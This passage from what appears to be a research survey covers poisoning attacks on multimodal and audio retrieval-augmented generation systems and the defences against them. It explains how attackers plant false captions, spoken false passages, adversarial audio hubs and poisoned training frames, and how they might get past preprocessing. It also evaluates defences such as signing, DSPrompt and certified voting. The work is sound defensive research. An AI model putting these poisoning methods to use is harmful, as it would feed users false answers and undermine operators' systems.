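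Wen and colleagues give reasons for each part of their caption but did not remove the parts one at a time, unlike Zou and colleagues, who did this for text. They report no results for the anchor alone, the payload alone, or a caption that simply names the target. They claim that acoustic details steer generation better than a label and that a horror target works better than rock. Both claims are plausible, but they did not measure either.

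They also tested only one generator and no defences. A language model that rewrites the request could make a large difference. It receives the user's own words along with the captions, so it might drop a persistent rumble from a description of sleep music, or it might keep it. The mild captions in the sleep example would probably get through, since they contain little that a rewriter would remove.

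At this point in Ding and colleagues' system, the participants themselves chose which terms to borrow. The system can also search for captions by the sound of their recordings. The anchor doesn't affect the ranking in that kind of search, and the attacker would need to attach the false caption to a suitable recording, such as a genuine piece of sleep music.

Other systems retrieve the audio itself. *Multimodal Music Generation with Explicit Bridges and Retrieval Augmentation* (2024) describes a music generator that compares audio embeddings to find similar pieces in a database of 25,046 entries. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2024) condition a general sound generator on retrieved recordings. If a generator receives only the recording, a poisoned caption cannot reach it, though the caption might still affect which recording the system selects.

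Newer music systems may not need retrieved captions. Wu and colleagues cite ACE-Step 1.5 and Qwen-Music, which expand short requests with a language model, and their own system does the same without searching a collection. Its score for requested features rose from 0.689 to 0.748 when GPT-5.6 Sol filled in the missing details. They did not compare this with retrieval, so it is unknown whether retrieved captions add anything a current language model can't supply. If an operator finds that they don't, removing the collection would prevent this attack.

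## Why poisoning of audio collections has been studied less

Each published attack on audio collections covers only part of the problem. Zhang and colleagues altered sounds so that a retriever returned them for unrelated searches, but did not pass them to a generator. Wen and colleagues measured a music generator's output, but changed only captions. Five searches of the preprint server arXiv found no attack that puts altered speech, sound or music files into a RAG knowledge base and measures the generated output, though one may exist elsewhere, such as in conference proceedings.

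Wen and colleagues call the security of audio-based RAG underexplored, and Ha and colleagues list audio as an open direction for extending their work on images. Neither team investigates why audio has been studied less, so all explanations are inferences, though there is evidence for and against most of them.

### What an attacker could reach in an audio system

Suppose a knowledge base holds recorded talks, and a user asks who composed the "Sabre Dance". The right answer is Aram Khachaturian, but an attacker wants the system to output "Prokofiev".

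Many systems transcribe each recording when it arrives, then search the transcripts and pass the results to the generator. An attacker can upload a recording of someone reading out the target question, followed by a false passage, for example about Prokofiev. Once the speech recogniser has transcribed the recording, the sound no longer matters and the attack is the same as the text attack in *PoisonedRAG*.

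Some speech systems don't have an audio collection. The retriever in *A Multimodal Dense Retrieval Approach for Speech-Based Open-Domain Question Answering* (Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas, 2024) takes spoken questions but searches written passages, so an attacker would still poison it by adding text.

Newer designs skip the transcript. Min, Mundnich and colleagues (2024), in *Speech Retrieval-Augmented Generation without Automatic Speech Recognition*, attached a speech encoder to an existing text retriever. They trained the combination so that the embedding $e_s$ of a recording matches the embedding $e_t$ of its correct transcript:

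$$\mathcal{L}=1-\frac{e_s\cdot e_t}{\|e_s\|\,\|e_t\|}$$

The loss used to train Min and colleagues' retriever reaches zero only when the two embeddings point in the same direction. The contrastive loss behind CLIP and CLAP does not require this, so Min and colleagues' retriever should have a much smaller modality gap, which would make it harder for a universal hub to outrank unpoisoned recordings.

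An attacker with the retriever's parameters can adjust a waveform in tiny steps, which is impossible with words. Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker could alter images or sounds this way to target text searches, where people would easily notice strange wording.

*WavRAG* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2025) combines sound and text in one knowledge base, where an entry may be a recording, a passage or both. The generator receives the highest-ranked entries. A poisoned recording could therefore outrank the written documents that the generator would otherwise use to answer a question.

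CLAP-based systems search for sounds other than speech. Chen and colleagues list earlier uses of retrieval in audio captioning, sound generation and music generation. Wen and colleagues describe a sound generator that uses CLAP to retrieve examples of rare sounds, because the generator has seen few of them in training.

| Design | What sets the rank | What the generator receives | A simple poisoned entry |
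|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribe, then search text | Transcript | Transcript | False passage read aloud |
| Embed speech directly | Recording | Recording | False passage read aloud, with or without altered samples |
| Search sounds with CLAP | Recording | Recording, caption or both | Misleading or altered sound |
| Search captions | Caption | Caption, recording or both | False caption |

### Audio systems came later

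The simplest explanation is that attackers have had few audio systems to study. In *SpeechDPR*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024) describe their retriever as the first known end-to-end system for finding spoken passages that answer a question. Min and colleagues claimed the first fully speech-based solution to question answering over speech in December 2024, and Chen and colleagues claimed the first RAG framework with native audio support two months later. The claims overlap, but all of them place the start of this kind of work in 2024 or early 2025.

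MuRAG, a system that answers questions from images and text, appeared in 2022, and the attacks by Ha, Liu and their colleagues followed in 2025. For text, *PoisonedRAG* appeared about four years after RAG. A similar delay after the first speech retrievers would end in 2027 or 2028, so the absence of an attack on them isn't surprising yet.

This explanation works less well for other sounds. The oldest captioning system that Chen and colleagues cite dates from 2020, so researchers have had as much time with these systems as with text. Many may not have thought of captioning systems as RAG. Edemacu and Shokri, for instance, describe multimodal RAG as the retrieval of image-text pairs.

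Retrieval over long recordings is still difficult even without an attacker. *PlanRAG-Audio* (2026) calls it an open challenge because a system has to keep track of changing speakers, emotions and background sounds.

### Transcription makes the problem look familiar

If a transcript replaces the recording, researchers may assume that work on text already covers the attack. Min and colleagues compared correct transcripts with the output of two speech recognisers, one better than the other, and with their own system, which uses the recordings directly. Their results largely support the assumption for retrieval.

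One test used Wikipedia passages read by a synthetic voice (SpokenSQuAD), and the other used speeches from the European Parliament (VoxPopuli). The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing or added words per hundred words spoken. "Found" is the share of questions with the right passage among the top five results, and "answered" is the share of generated answers that contain the right answer word for word.

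| Form of the passages | SpokenSQuAD: found | SpokenSQuAD: answered | VoxPopuli: found | VoxPopuli: answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct transcript | 97.1% | 75.1% | 99.4% | 90.8% |
| Better recogniser (error rate about 20% and 17%) | 95.3% | 50.2% | 98.3% | 74.7% |
| Worse recogniser (error rate about 35% and 45%) | 87.7% | 26.8% | 71.1% | 45.1% |
| Recording, no transcript | 97.0% | 35.2% | 99.5% | 80.5% |

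With the better speech recogniser, retrieval performance fell by less than 2 percentage points, so a false passage read aloud would probably be about as easy to retrieve as a written one. Answer quality fell much more. In one case, the recogniser transcribed the name of the composer of the "Sabre Dance" as "aram cocheterien", and the generator repeated the mistake.

An attacker can avoid this by choosing a name that recognisers know and using a clear synthetic voice. If the genuine talks are noisy, the poisoned recording might have the most accurate transcript in the results. Min and colleagues' figures can't confirm this, because each test used the same recogniser for all the passages.

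Transcription also gives attackers an option that text doesn't, because small changes to a recording can make a speech recogniser write words that no listener hears. A moderator could hear a harmless talk about gardening while the knowledge base stores a false passage about Prokofiev. Researchers have studied such misrecognition for years, and adding the result to a knowledge base looks like a small further step.

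### Small collections and few factual questions

Zhang and colleagues searched only 816 sounds, and Wen and colleagues' music collection held 5,521 captions. By contrast, Liu and colleagues attacked a knowledge base of 481,782 image-text pairs.

A small collection can still be attacked, but the result is less convincing because the poisoned entry is more likely to be retrieved by chance. Ten results drawn at random from 816 sounds and one poisoned entry would include the poisoned one 1.2% of the time, compared with about 0.002% in a collection the size of Liu and colleagues'. Researchers could build larger audio collections, since Li, Doddipatla and Woodland (2026), in *Text-Prompted CLAP*, trained their encoder on 601,000 pairs of recordings and captions.

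Factual questions are harder to find, at least for sounds other than speech. To measure whether poisoning causes false answers, researchers need questions whose correct answers are in the collection. The standard sound collections, AudioCaps and Clotho, pair recordings with descriptions. A clip of a barking dog matches a search for barking dogs, but it can be used to answer few factual questions.

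New benchmarks only partly fill this gap. *ReasonAudio* (2026) tests whether retrievers can handle searches that require reasoning, but it covers only retrieval. In *AudioRAG*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote question-answer pairs that require both listening and looking things up, and found that even leading audio models struggled with them. But their systems search the web, so an attacker might do better to plant a web page than an audio clip.

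The lack of benchmarks explains very little of why poisoning speech collections has been studied less. SpokenSQuAD already comes with questions and answers, and Min and colleagues made their own from the parliamentary speeches. They used one language model to extract names and another to write a question that each name answers. Someone studying poisoning could do the same and add a false name.

### Weaker retrieval

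Sound retrieval has also been less accurate than image retrieval, which makes an attack harder to measure. The table shows how often a text search returned the right item first when there was no attack. The ImageBind figures come from Zhang and colleagues, and the others from Li and colleagues, who developed TP-CLAP.

| Encoder | Photographs (COCO) | Sounds (AudioCaps) | Sounds (Clotho) |
|---|---|---|---|
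| ImageBind | 48.4% | 10.6% | – |
| LAION-CLAP | – | 35.1% | 16.9% |
| MS-CLAP | – | 35.6% | 15.7% |
| GLAP | – | 41.7% | 19.4% |
| TP-CLAP | – | 42.6% | 21.3% |

ImageBind was far worse at finding the right sound than the right photograph, although it had far fewer sounds to search. The median rank was 2 for the right photograph and 13 for the right sound.

Much of that difference seems to be due to the encoder. The CLAP models come close to ImageBind's rate for photographs on AudioCaps, though not on Clotho. (Li and colleagues' training data included both datasets, so their model may do worse on an unfamiliar collection.)

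Even TP-CLAP returned the wrong sound first for 57% of the AudioCaps searches, so an operator who sees an irrelevant result has little reason to suspect poisoning. A researcher who measures only the fall in correct results will also underestimate an attack, because ImageBind's score on sounds could fall by at most 10.6 points.

Counting how often the poisoned sound ranks first has the opposite problem, because it includes searches that would have returned a wrong sound anyway. Zhang and colleagues' averages imply that their hub displaced the right sound in about 31% of the searches that ImageBind had answered correctly, and ranked first in about 55% of those it had answered incorrectly.

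Mixed collections are harder still for CLAP. When Chen and colleagues used it to search their whole collection of sounds and text, it ranked the right entry first only 0.01% of the time, compared with 27.3% for their own retriever. The modality gap may be the reason, since text entries can outrank sounds for a text query regardless of their content.

Weak retrieval can't explain why nobody seems to have attacked systems that retrieve speech, because Min and colleagues' retriever found the right recording among its top five results for at least 97% of questions in both tests.

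### Audio security researchers worked on speech recognition

Audio security researchers studied poisoning well before *PoisonedRAG*, but their attacks targeted the training data of speech recognisers. In *VENOMAVE*, Aghakhani, Schönherr and colleagues (2020) presented what they describe as the first such attack. The attacker wants the trained recogniser to transcribe one particular recording of "eight" as "nine".

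The recogniser cuts speech into short, overlapping frames. A neural network assigns each frame to a state, which stands for a small part of a word, and another component finds the most probable words for that sequence of states.

The attacker picks a typical sequence of states for "nine" and works on one frame of the target recording at a time. For each frame, the attacker takes training frames that already belong to the wanted state and alters them until their average matches the target frame inside the network:

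$$\min_{x_1,\dots,x_P}\ \frac{1}{2M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{\Big\|\Phi^{(m)}(x_\tau)-\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\Phi^{(m)}(x_p)\Big\|^2}{\big\|\Phi^{(m)}(x_\tau)\big\|^2}$$

Here $x_\tau$ is the target frame, $x_1,\dots,x_P$ are the poisoned frames, and $\Phi^{(m)}$ gives the output of the second-to-last layer in the $m$th of $M$ surrogate networks. The last layer is a linear classifier, so if it assigns all the poisoned frames to one state, it also assigns the average of their $\Phi^{(m)}$ outputs to that state. This attack moves the average of many items to one target, unlike an adversarial hub, which is a single item moved to the average of many queries.

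The attack succeeded 86.67% of the time on spoken digits after altering about 25 seconds of audio, or 0.17% of the training set. The success rate was still as high as 73.33% when the researchers simulated playing the target recording aloud in a room. With a larger vocabulary, the attack succeeded 80% of the time after altering 117 seconds of audio.

This attack is harder than poisoning a knowledge base, because the attacker has to plant the altered recordings before training, and they must still work on a network the attacker hasn't seen. So audio researchers evidently had the skills to attack retrieval.

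Research on audio attacks has mostly focused on speech models. *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (2025) cites many attacks on speech recognition and classification, which plant hidden triggers in a speaker's rhythm, phonemes or emotional tone. *Hidden in the Noise* (2025) applied hidden triggers to audio language models, and *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) examined noise played to such models.

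Researchers may have focused on other areas, but that wouldn't explain why they chose them. The late arrival of audio RAG may also explain the gap, since it barely existed when voice assistants were already in millions of homes.

### Whether audio is harder to attack

Researchers might also have tried to poison audio collections, failed, and not published the results, as often happens with failed attacks. Several properties of sound could make these attacks harder.

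People may hear the alteration, especially in a quiet recording. Aghakhani and colleagues used a model of human hearing to make their changes less noticeable, and listeners transcribed more than 85% of the poisoned recordings correctly. The words were therefore still clear, but listeners may also have heard a hiss behind them.

But audibility only protects a collection if someone listens to the clips. A moderator can scan a page of thumbnails in seconds but has to play sounds one at a time. Playing 601,000 ten-second clips would take nearly 1,700 hours.

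Resampling audio to a lower rate can remove part of an alteration. Min and colleagues' speech encoder takes audio sampled 16,000 times a second, which can't represent frequencies above 8,000 hertz. LAION-CLAP takes 48,000 samples a second, which covers frequencies up to 24,000 hertz. A pattern that relies on frequencies above 8,000 hertz would disappear if a website stored its uploads at the lower rate. An attacker who knows the rate can keep the pattern below 8,000 hertz.

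Ordinary volume adjustment may also interfere with poisoning. In *Probing Low-Level Acoustic Attribute Encoding in CLAP Audio Embeddings*, Martel, Hennessy-Priest and Cho (2026) used a simple linear formula to predict a recording's loudness and reverberation from its CLAP embedding. Across five datasets, the formula explained at least 76% of the variation in loudness and 67% in reverberation. A site that evens out the volume of its uploads therefore probably shifts their embeddings, and could move a carefully placed recording away from its target.

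The same finding may help an attacker. Martel and colleagues found that the embeddings of words describing acoustics line up with the direction for reverberation. Adding an echo to a recording might therefore bring it closer to searches for echoing sounds. Compression wouldn't remove the echo, though it might remove a faint pattern.

Lossy compression, such as MP3, discards detail that people hardly notice, and attackers would like to hide their changes in that detail. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (2026) studies compression as a defense against attacks on speech recognition. The closest evidence for poisoned audio collections comes from images. Zhang and colleagues prepared their hub for compression and other processing, so it kept some of its effect afterward.

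Cutting recordings into segments may be the largest obstacle for attackers. *Confundo* (2026) reports that earlier attacks on text collections work only when the system doesn't preprocess the document, for instance when it is short. Splitting a longer document into chunks can separate the part that gets it retrieved from the part that misleads the generator. In a long recording, the repeated question and the false claim about Prokofiev could end up in different segments. To avoid this, the attacker could upload a short clip or repeat both parts every few seconds.

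The generator may also fail to use the recordings it receives. In Min and colleagues' tests on SpokenSQuAD, retrieval from recordings was almost perfect, but the generator answered only 35.2% of questions correctly, compared with 75.1% from correct text. If it fails to use true statements in speech, it will probably fail to use false ones too. Min and colleagues suspect the cause was the length of the passages, which averaged about a minute. With parliamentary speeches of about ten seconds, the generator answered 80.5% of questions correctly. An attacker can keep recordings short, and better audio models would make the attack easier.

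For universal hubs, a rough calculation shows what to measure. Saijo and colleagues found that recordings had a similarity of about 0.4 with their own captions in two CLAP models. By the square-root rule for hubs, a sound at the exact centre of the queries would match that score if two different queries had an average similarity of $0.4^2=0.16$. Zhang and colleagues' altered photograph reached only about 0.86 of the ideal score. A sound that did equally well would need

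$$\left(\frac{0.4}{0.86}\right)^2\approx 0.22$$

The corresponding figure for captions in ImageBind was 0.219. If CLAP's figure is similar, a hub would score about as high as the average right recording, but if it is much lower, the hub would usually score below the right recording. Anyone with a CLAP model and a few hundred captions could check this in minutes.

Speech seems less tested rather than harder to attack, because a false passage read aloud needs no hidden pattern that processing could destroy. It is unclear whether other sounds are harder to attack. Attacks on them may depend on altered samples, and the main evidence comes from a test by Zhang and colleagues that did not use a CLAP model.

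### An experiment that would tell

A useful experiment would compare the same false claim in different forms. It could use a speech collection of 100,000 recorded passages and 500 factual questions that the generator can't answer without retrieval. With that many questions, a measured success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. Repeating the test with 1,000 and 10,000 passages would show whether larger collections are harder to poison.

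The attacker adds one entry per question, and the researchers test each question separately so that other poisoned entries don't affect the result.

| Version of the poisoned entry | What it tests |
|---|---|
| False passage as text, in a written copy of the collection | How well ordinary text poisoning works |
| The same passage read aloud | What the attacker loses by using speech |
| The same recording, altered to rank higher | What the attacker gains from the retriever's parameters |
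| Harmless recording, altered in the same way | Whether the altered samples work without matching words |

Researchers should test at least one system that searches transcripts and one that embeds recordings directly. They should test attackers with three levels of access: permission to upload files, a surrogate retriever, and the real retriever's parameters. Before indexing the files, they should resample and compress them, adjust their volume, and cut them into segments at points the attacker can't predict. They should run two versions of each attack, one designed to withstand these steps and one not.

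Researchers could test CLAP on a smaller collection of sounds, using at least two models with different audio encoders. The questions should depend on the sound itself, such as whether a certain bird's call rises or falls in pitch. The attacker can then edit a genuine recording so that a rising call falls, as Vis-Poison edits photographs.

The main result should be the increase in the attacker's chosen answer:

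$$\Delta=P(\text{false answer}\mid\text{poisoned collection})-P(\text{false answer}\mid\text{clean collection})$$

Researchers should subtract the clean rate because a system with weak retrieval gives many wrong answers even without an attack, and some will happen to match the attacker's. They should also report how often the system retrieves the poisoned recording and how often the generator repeats its claim once it is retrieved. Without these two rates, a low $\Delta$ could mean either that the retriever missed the recording or that the generator did not repeat its claim.

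Listeners should transcribe the altered speech, as in *VENOMAVE*, and also try to pick out each altered copy when they hear it beside the original. In 400 such comparisons, people who were guessing would usually be right 45% to 55% of the time.

If the spoken passage produces nearly the same $\Delta$ as the written one, storing passages as speech gives a collection no real protection. If altered sounds lose their advantage after processing, even when the attacker has prepared for it, while altered photographs keep theirs after comparable processing, then sound is harder to attack than images.

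## Defences for multimodal knowledge bases

An operator can act against a poisoned entry when someone submits it, while it is in the vector store, when the retriever ranks it, or when the generator uses it. Checks at submission run once per entry, whereas checks at ranking or generation usually slow down every query.

| Place | What the operator checks | Attack it could stop | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
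| Admission | Who supplied the entry | Anonymous uploads | Turns away contributors who can't prove their identity |
| Stored index | Whether entries have changed, and how the encoder places them | Edited entries, adversarial pixel patterns | A pass over the whole collection |
| Ranking | Whether an entry attracts too many queries or has suspicious neighbours | Universal hubs, groups of similar poisoned entries | Extra work per query |
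| Generation | How far one entry can change the answer | A minority of poisoned entries | Extra generator calls |

The consistency and anomaly checks in *MM-PoisonRAG* missed most poisoned entries. Checking who supplied an entry does not require recognising a good forgery by its content.

### Admission: who supplied the entry

*RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) applies a method from software security to a government text collection. Software companies sign their programs so that customers can detect tampering, and RAGShield requires similar proof for each document.

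The supplier computes a hash of the document, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character, then signs the hash, the source's name and the time with a secret key. When the document arrives, the operator strips out hidden text, recomputes the hash and checks the signature against the supplier's public key. The system blocks any document whose signature is missing or invalid, or whose text is more than 20% hidden content.

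A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key supplied this exact content, but not that it is true. A furniture seller with a valid key can sign a doctored photograph of a chair. RAGShield therefore also compares each new document with those already in the collection. It flags a document that resembles an authoritative one but is not nearly identical to it, has few similar documents to support it, or differs greatly from the usual content on its topic.

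Patil tested the system on 500 Wikipedia passages with 200 questions and 63 malicious documents. The table gives attack success rates.

| Attacker | No defence | Signing only | Content checks only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider without a signature | 13.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Outsider with a forged signature | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hidden text in a document | 8.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Insider with a valid key | 8.0% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% |
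| Insider who also knows the defence | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0% | 0% |

Signing alone did nothing against insiders. The content checks reached 0% without signatures, so this experiment doesn't show that signing adds protection beyond those checks.

The perfect scores should be treated with some caution. Legitimate updates on familiar topics also resemble authoritative documents without matching them, so the first content check would probably flag many of these updates. Patil reports no false alarms, but the setup lists no new legitimate documents that could have caused one. The results also stayed perfect when Patil varied the thresholds widely, which suggests that the test was easy. *RAGShield* doesn't define attack success, and Patil ran no automated test with a deployed language model, so the rates may measure whether poisoned documents were retrieved rather than whether they affected the answers.

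Patil also offers a guarantee against outsiders who can't forge signatures. If a share $p$ of the documents has valid signatures, then

$$\text{success rate}\le(1-p)\times\text{success rate without the defence}$$

Signing only a fraction $p$ of the collection doesn't give partial protection, because the guarantee depends on refusing unsigned entries. Suppose 99% of the photographs have signatures but the operator still accepts unsigned ones. An unsigned picture of the café with a red door can then rank first, however many signed pictures the collection holds. If the operator rejects every new unsigned entry, the outsider fails whatever the value of $p$, although poison added before the rule may remain.

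Signing could work for images, but the signature has to cover the image and its caption together. Otherwise an attacker could attach a false caption to a signed image, as in MM-MEPA. The operator also has to check the signature before resizing or recompressing the file, because either step changes the hash.

Patil estimates that the computation takes only about 6 milliseconds per document and 10 per query. Organising the signing is harder, because most government documents have no signatures yet, and a site that relies on customers' photographs would have to give keys to its customers, including any attackers among them.

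### The stored index: edits after admission

RAGShield's content checks examine only new documents. Patil exploited this by having an insider replace 20 existing documents with copies that differed in one number, such as 1789 instead of 1788. The attack succeeded 17.5% of the time against the full system. The average similarity between originals and copies was 0.9964, so a check based on embeddings had almost no difference to detect.

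Patil proposes recording each document's hash at deployment and requiring a new signature for any change. This should detect any unsigned edit, including a repainted door in a photograph, because the hash changes even when the embedding barely changes. But it can't detect an entry that was already false when the operator recorded its hash.

The content checks also work less well when the collection already contains poison, because they use the current collection as their standard. New attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time when 5% of the collection was already poisoned, and 12.9% of the time when 10% was.

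### DSPrompt: changing how the encoder reacts

*DSPrompt* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) changes the entries' embeddings rather than the entries themselves. An adversarial picture may rank high because the encoder is too sensitive to small pixel changes. Making the encoder less sensitive should lower that picture's score without much affecting a genuine photograph, which ranks high because of what it shows.

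CLIP's encoders turn a picture or sentence into a sequence of vectors, called tokens, and process them in a stack of layers. A soft prompt consists of extra tokens whose values are learned in training rather than taken from the input. DSPrompt inserts one extra token into each layer in the lowest third of the stack, two in the middle third and four in the top third. The extra tokens influence the others within a layer and are then removed. The original encoder stays frozen, and the soft prompts add less than 1% to its parameters.

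Training pits a simulated attacker against the soft prompts, written $\theta$:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(\theta;q,d^+,\tilde d)\big],\qquad \tilde d=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon,\ T\in\mathcal{T}} s_\theta\big(q,(I_0+\delta,T)\big)$$

Here $q$ is a query, $d^+$ is its legitimate match and $s_\theta$ is the similarity score with the soft prompts in place. The attacker first picks the text $T$ that brings the entry closest to the query from a set of templates $\mathcal{T}$. The templates combine a description with a false or useless answer, and some also repeat the query. The attacker then adjusts the picture $I_0$ for 20 steps within a budget of 0.05, or about 13/255. Each query gets two poisoned entries, and the attacker prepares new ones at every training step, so the soft prompts can't just learn a fixed set.

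The loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{q\to d}+0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{d\to q}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}}$$

The first is CLIP's contrastive loss with the poisoned entries added to the wrong matches. The second applies the loss in the other direction, matching each document to its own query, and is meant to suppress hubs. The third penalises any movement of clean embeddings from their original positions. One weakness is that training also preserves the original encoder's mistakes, because $d^+$ is whichever clean entry that encoder ranked first.

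Training used 5,000 queries that were not in the tests. The main retriever was OpenCLIP, and the generators were LLaVA and Qwen-VL. Liu, Lai and colleagues tested the class version of PoisonedEye, the global attack GPA-Rt from *MM-PoisonRAG*, and the clean-label version of Poisoned-MRAG. They compared DSPrompt with RoCLIP, an encoder-training method they adapted to rerank results by how well each image fits its text.

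| Attack and dataset | Poisoned entry first: no defence | Poisoned entry first: DSPrompt | Attacker's answer: no defence | Attacker's answer: RoCLIP | Attacker's answer: DSPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedEye, Places365 (scenes) | 82.3% | 6.7% | 81.2% | 26.0% | 6.7% |
| PoisonedEye, ImageNet (objects) | 71.4% | 4.4% | 62.7% | 32.3% | 4.4% |
| GPA-Rt, WebQA | 73.0% | 0.3% | 87.0% | 38.0% | 0.6% |
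| Clean-label, InfoSeek | 100% | 18.0% | 60.0% | 58.0% | 12.0% |

On Places365, DSPrompt lowered the average similarity between poisoned entries and queries from 0.68 to 0.53, while the average for clean entries fell only from 0.67 to 0.64. The defence also reduced attack success with SigLIP as the retriever, and adding ten poisoned entries instead of one made almost no difference.

On InfoSeek, poisoned entries still ranked first for nine of 50 queries, or 18%, although Liu, Lai and colleagues write that this rate fell to single digits on all four benchmarks. With so few queries, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 10% to 31%.

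They also describe the GPA-Rt and clean-label attacks as unseen in training, but both resemble attacks simulated in training. One training template states that the image and caption are always relevant and instructs the model to give a certain answer, much like the caption in GPA-Rt. The simulated attacker also raises an entry's similarity to a single query within a pixel budget, as the clean-label attack does. The results show that the defence works on pictures it wasn't trained on, but they are weaker evidence of how it handles unfamiliar kinds of attack.

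### What DSPrompt costs on ordinary questions

Liu, Lai and colleagues measured how often the defended system, under attack, gave the same answer as the system had given from a clean collection.

| Dataset | Same answer as clean | Attacker's answer | Some other answer, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places365 | 93.2% | 6.7% | 0.2% |
| ImageNet | 95.4% | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| WebQA | 80.2% | 0.6% | 19.2% |
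| InfoSeek | 70.0% | 12.0% | 18.0% |

The last column is what remains after subtracting the other two. On Places365 and ImageNet, almost every answer stayed the same where the attack failed. On WebQA, about a fifth of the answers changed even though the attack almost never succeeded. The new soft prompts may have retrieved different entries, since the top three results kept only 69.5% of their original relevance, as measured by the undefended encoder.

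A changed answer isn't necessarily wrong, because it is compared with the system's earlier answer rather than the correct one. *DSPrompt* gives no accuracy figures for a collection without poison, so it is unclear how much accuracy, if any, an operator who is never attacked would lose by using the defence.

The computing time DSPrompt adds is also uncertain. The average query took 6.7 seconds with DSPrompt, 3.6 without it and 11.1 with RoCLIP. But Liu, Lai and colleagues say retrieval needs no more computation than before, because the operator can compute the new embeddings in advance. A few extra tokens shouldn't nearly double the total time, so the measurement may include work that a deployed system would do only once.

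### An attacker who knows about DSPrompt

The simulated attacker in training knows the current soft prompts. But Liu, Lai and colleagues tested DSPrompt with poisoned entries prepared by the original attack methods, which did not optimise the pictures against the finished DSPrompt encoder. They describe this as the hardest test, partly because they used a stronger version of PoisonedEye. That version adapts to RoCLIP, a rival defence, by making the picture and text agree, so only RoCLIP faced an attack designed to evade it.

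A proper test would give the attacker the trained soft prompts and several hundred steps to optimise a picture against them. An operator might keep the soft prompts secret, but the attacker could train a similar set by following the published method. Until someone runs this test, the low rates have been shown only for attackers who haven't adapted to the defence.

Some attackers don't need to adapt, because their pictures have no pixel pattern to suppress. Examples are the copied picture in the dirty-label version of Poisoned-MRAG and a genuine photograph with a false caption. The experiment also doesn't cover Vis-Poison, because the generator received the captions of the retrieved entries but not their pictures, so a false detail visible only in a picture couldn't have reached it.

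### Ranking: trusted sources and suspicious neighbours

RAGShield also uses an entry's source in ranking. It multiplies similarity by a trust score $\tau$:

$$\text{score}(q,d)=\text{sim}(q,d)\cdot\tau(d)^{\alpha}$$

Official agency publications have a trust score of 0.8, and public comments have 0.3. The tests used $\alpha=1$. This setting could work badly for image searches, where similarity scores are often close together. In the café example, suppose the tourist office supplied the photograph of the lighthouse and visitors supplied both photographs of the door.

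| Photograph | Similarity | Trust | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse, tourist office | 0.14 | 0.8 | 0.112 |
| Red door, attacker | 0.34 | 0.3 | 0.102 |
| Green door, honest visitor | 0.31 | 0.3 | 0.093 |

The lighthouse now ranks first for a question about the door, and the attacker's picture still outranks the genuine one. A smaller $\alpha$ would reduce the first problem but not the second, since both visitors have the same trust score.

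Other ranking defences compare entries with each other. IRAG, which Luo, Feng and colleagues presented at the ACM Web Conference in 2026, combines image discrimination and image-text matching with what its title calls "hazard separation". According to Liu, Lai and colleagues, it needs several redundant references and extra computation for each query. They did not test IRAG, so their results don't show which defence works better. The need for redundant references looks like a serious limit when only one photograph can answer a question or when the attacker supplies most of the references.

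*GuardRAG* (2026), a text defence, groups the retrieved passages by similarity and removes suspicious groups. In 896 of 900 cases, poisoned passages were closer to each other than to legitimate ones. This helps against an attacker who adds five versions of the same false claim, but the local attack in *MM-PoisonRAG* adds only one entry per question, so there is no group to find. The defence could also remove genuine chest X-rays, because they form tight groups too.

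*TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) groups retrieved text using a second embedding model, looks for the two-part structure of a typical poisoned passage, and has a language model check the evidence for consistency. Against an attacker who rewords passages to evade the structural check, the consistency check cut attack success from 32.0% to 15.0% on Natural Questions. It added 16 to 19 seconds per query.

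A second embedding model is a promising defence for images. Adversarial hubs transferred poorly between unrelated encoders, so an operator could rescore the top results with an encoder of a different design and discard any whose score drops sharply. An attacker who guessed both encoders could optimise against them together, and the check would also miss a false picture that shows the right subject.

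Querybank normalisation, the remedy for universal hubs, also belongs at this stage. A search of arXiv for work from September 2026 onwards found new defences for text but none for multimodal collections, though it may have missed some.

### Generation: limiting what one entry can do

A defence at the last stage handles poison that has got past the earlier ones. *VaccineRAG* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains multimodal models to write an analysis of each retrieved sample before answering. This could help a generator discard an irrelevant hub, though it makes the response longer. A convincing photograph of a red door is harder to reject because nothing in it looks wrong.

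A certified defence offers a guarantee instead of a measured rate. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, a certified defence for text. It has the generator answer from each passage separately, then combines the answers. The separation matters because one malicious passage in a shared prompt can change how the model uses all the others.

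A simple majority vote shows how such a guarantee works. Suppose that the correct answer gets $n_1$ votes from a clean set of results and the runner-up gets $n_2$. The attacker then replaces $m$ of the entries. In the worst case, every replaced entry had voted for the correct answer and now votes for the runner-up, so the correct answer still wins if

$$n_1-m>n_2+m,\qquad\text{or}\qquad n_1-n_2>2m$$

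With seven votes to one, poisoning any two entries can't change the result, but poisoning three could produce a tie. This guarantee holds however the attacker wrote those entries, which makes it stronger than a test against known attacks, but it depends on how many of the results are poisoned. In Patil's experiment, a simulated version of RobustRAG kept attack success at or below 0.5%, and failed only when poisoned passages formed a majority of the results.

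Liu, Lai and colleagues describe the existing certified designs as text-only and difficult to extend to continuous changes in images. That difficulty applies to guarantees about how an encoder responds to pixel changes. The voting argument, however, makes no assumption about which vote a poisoned entry produces, so it would also hold for a photograph or recording.

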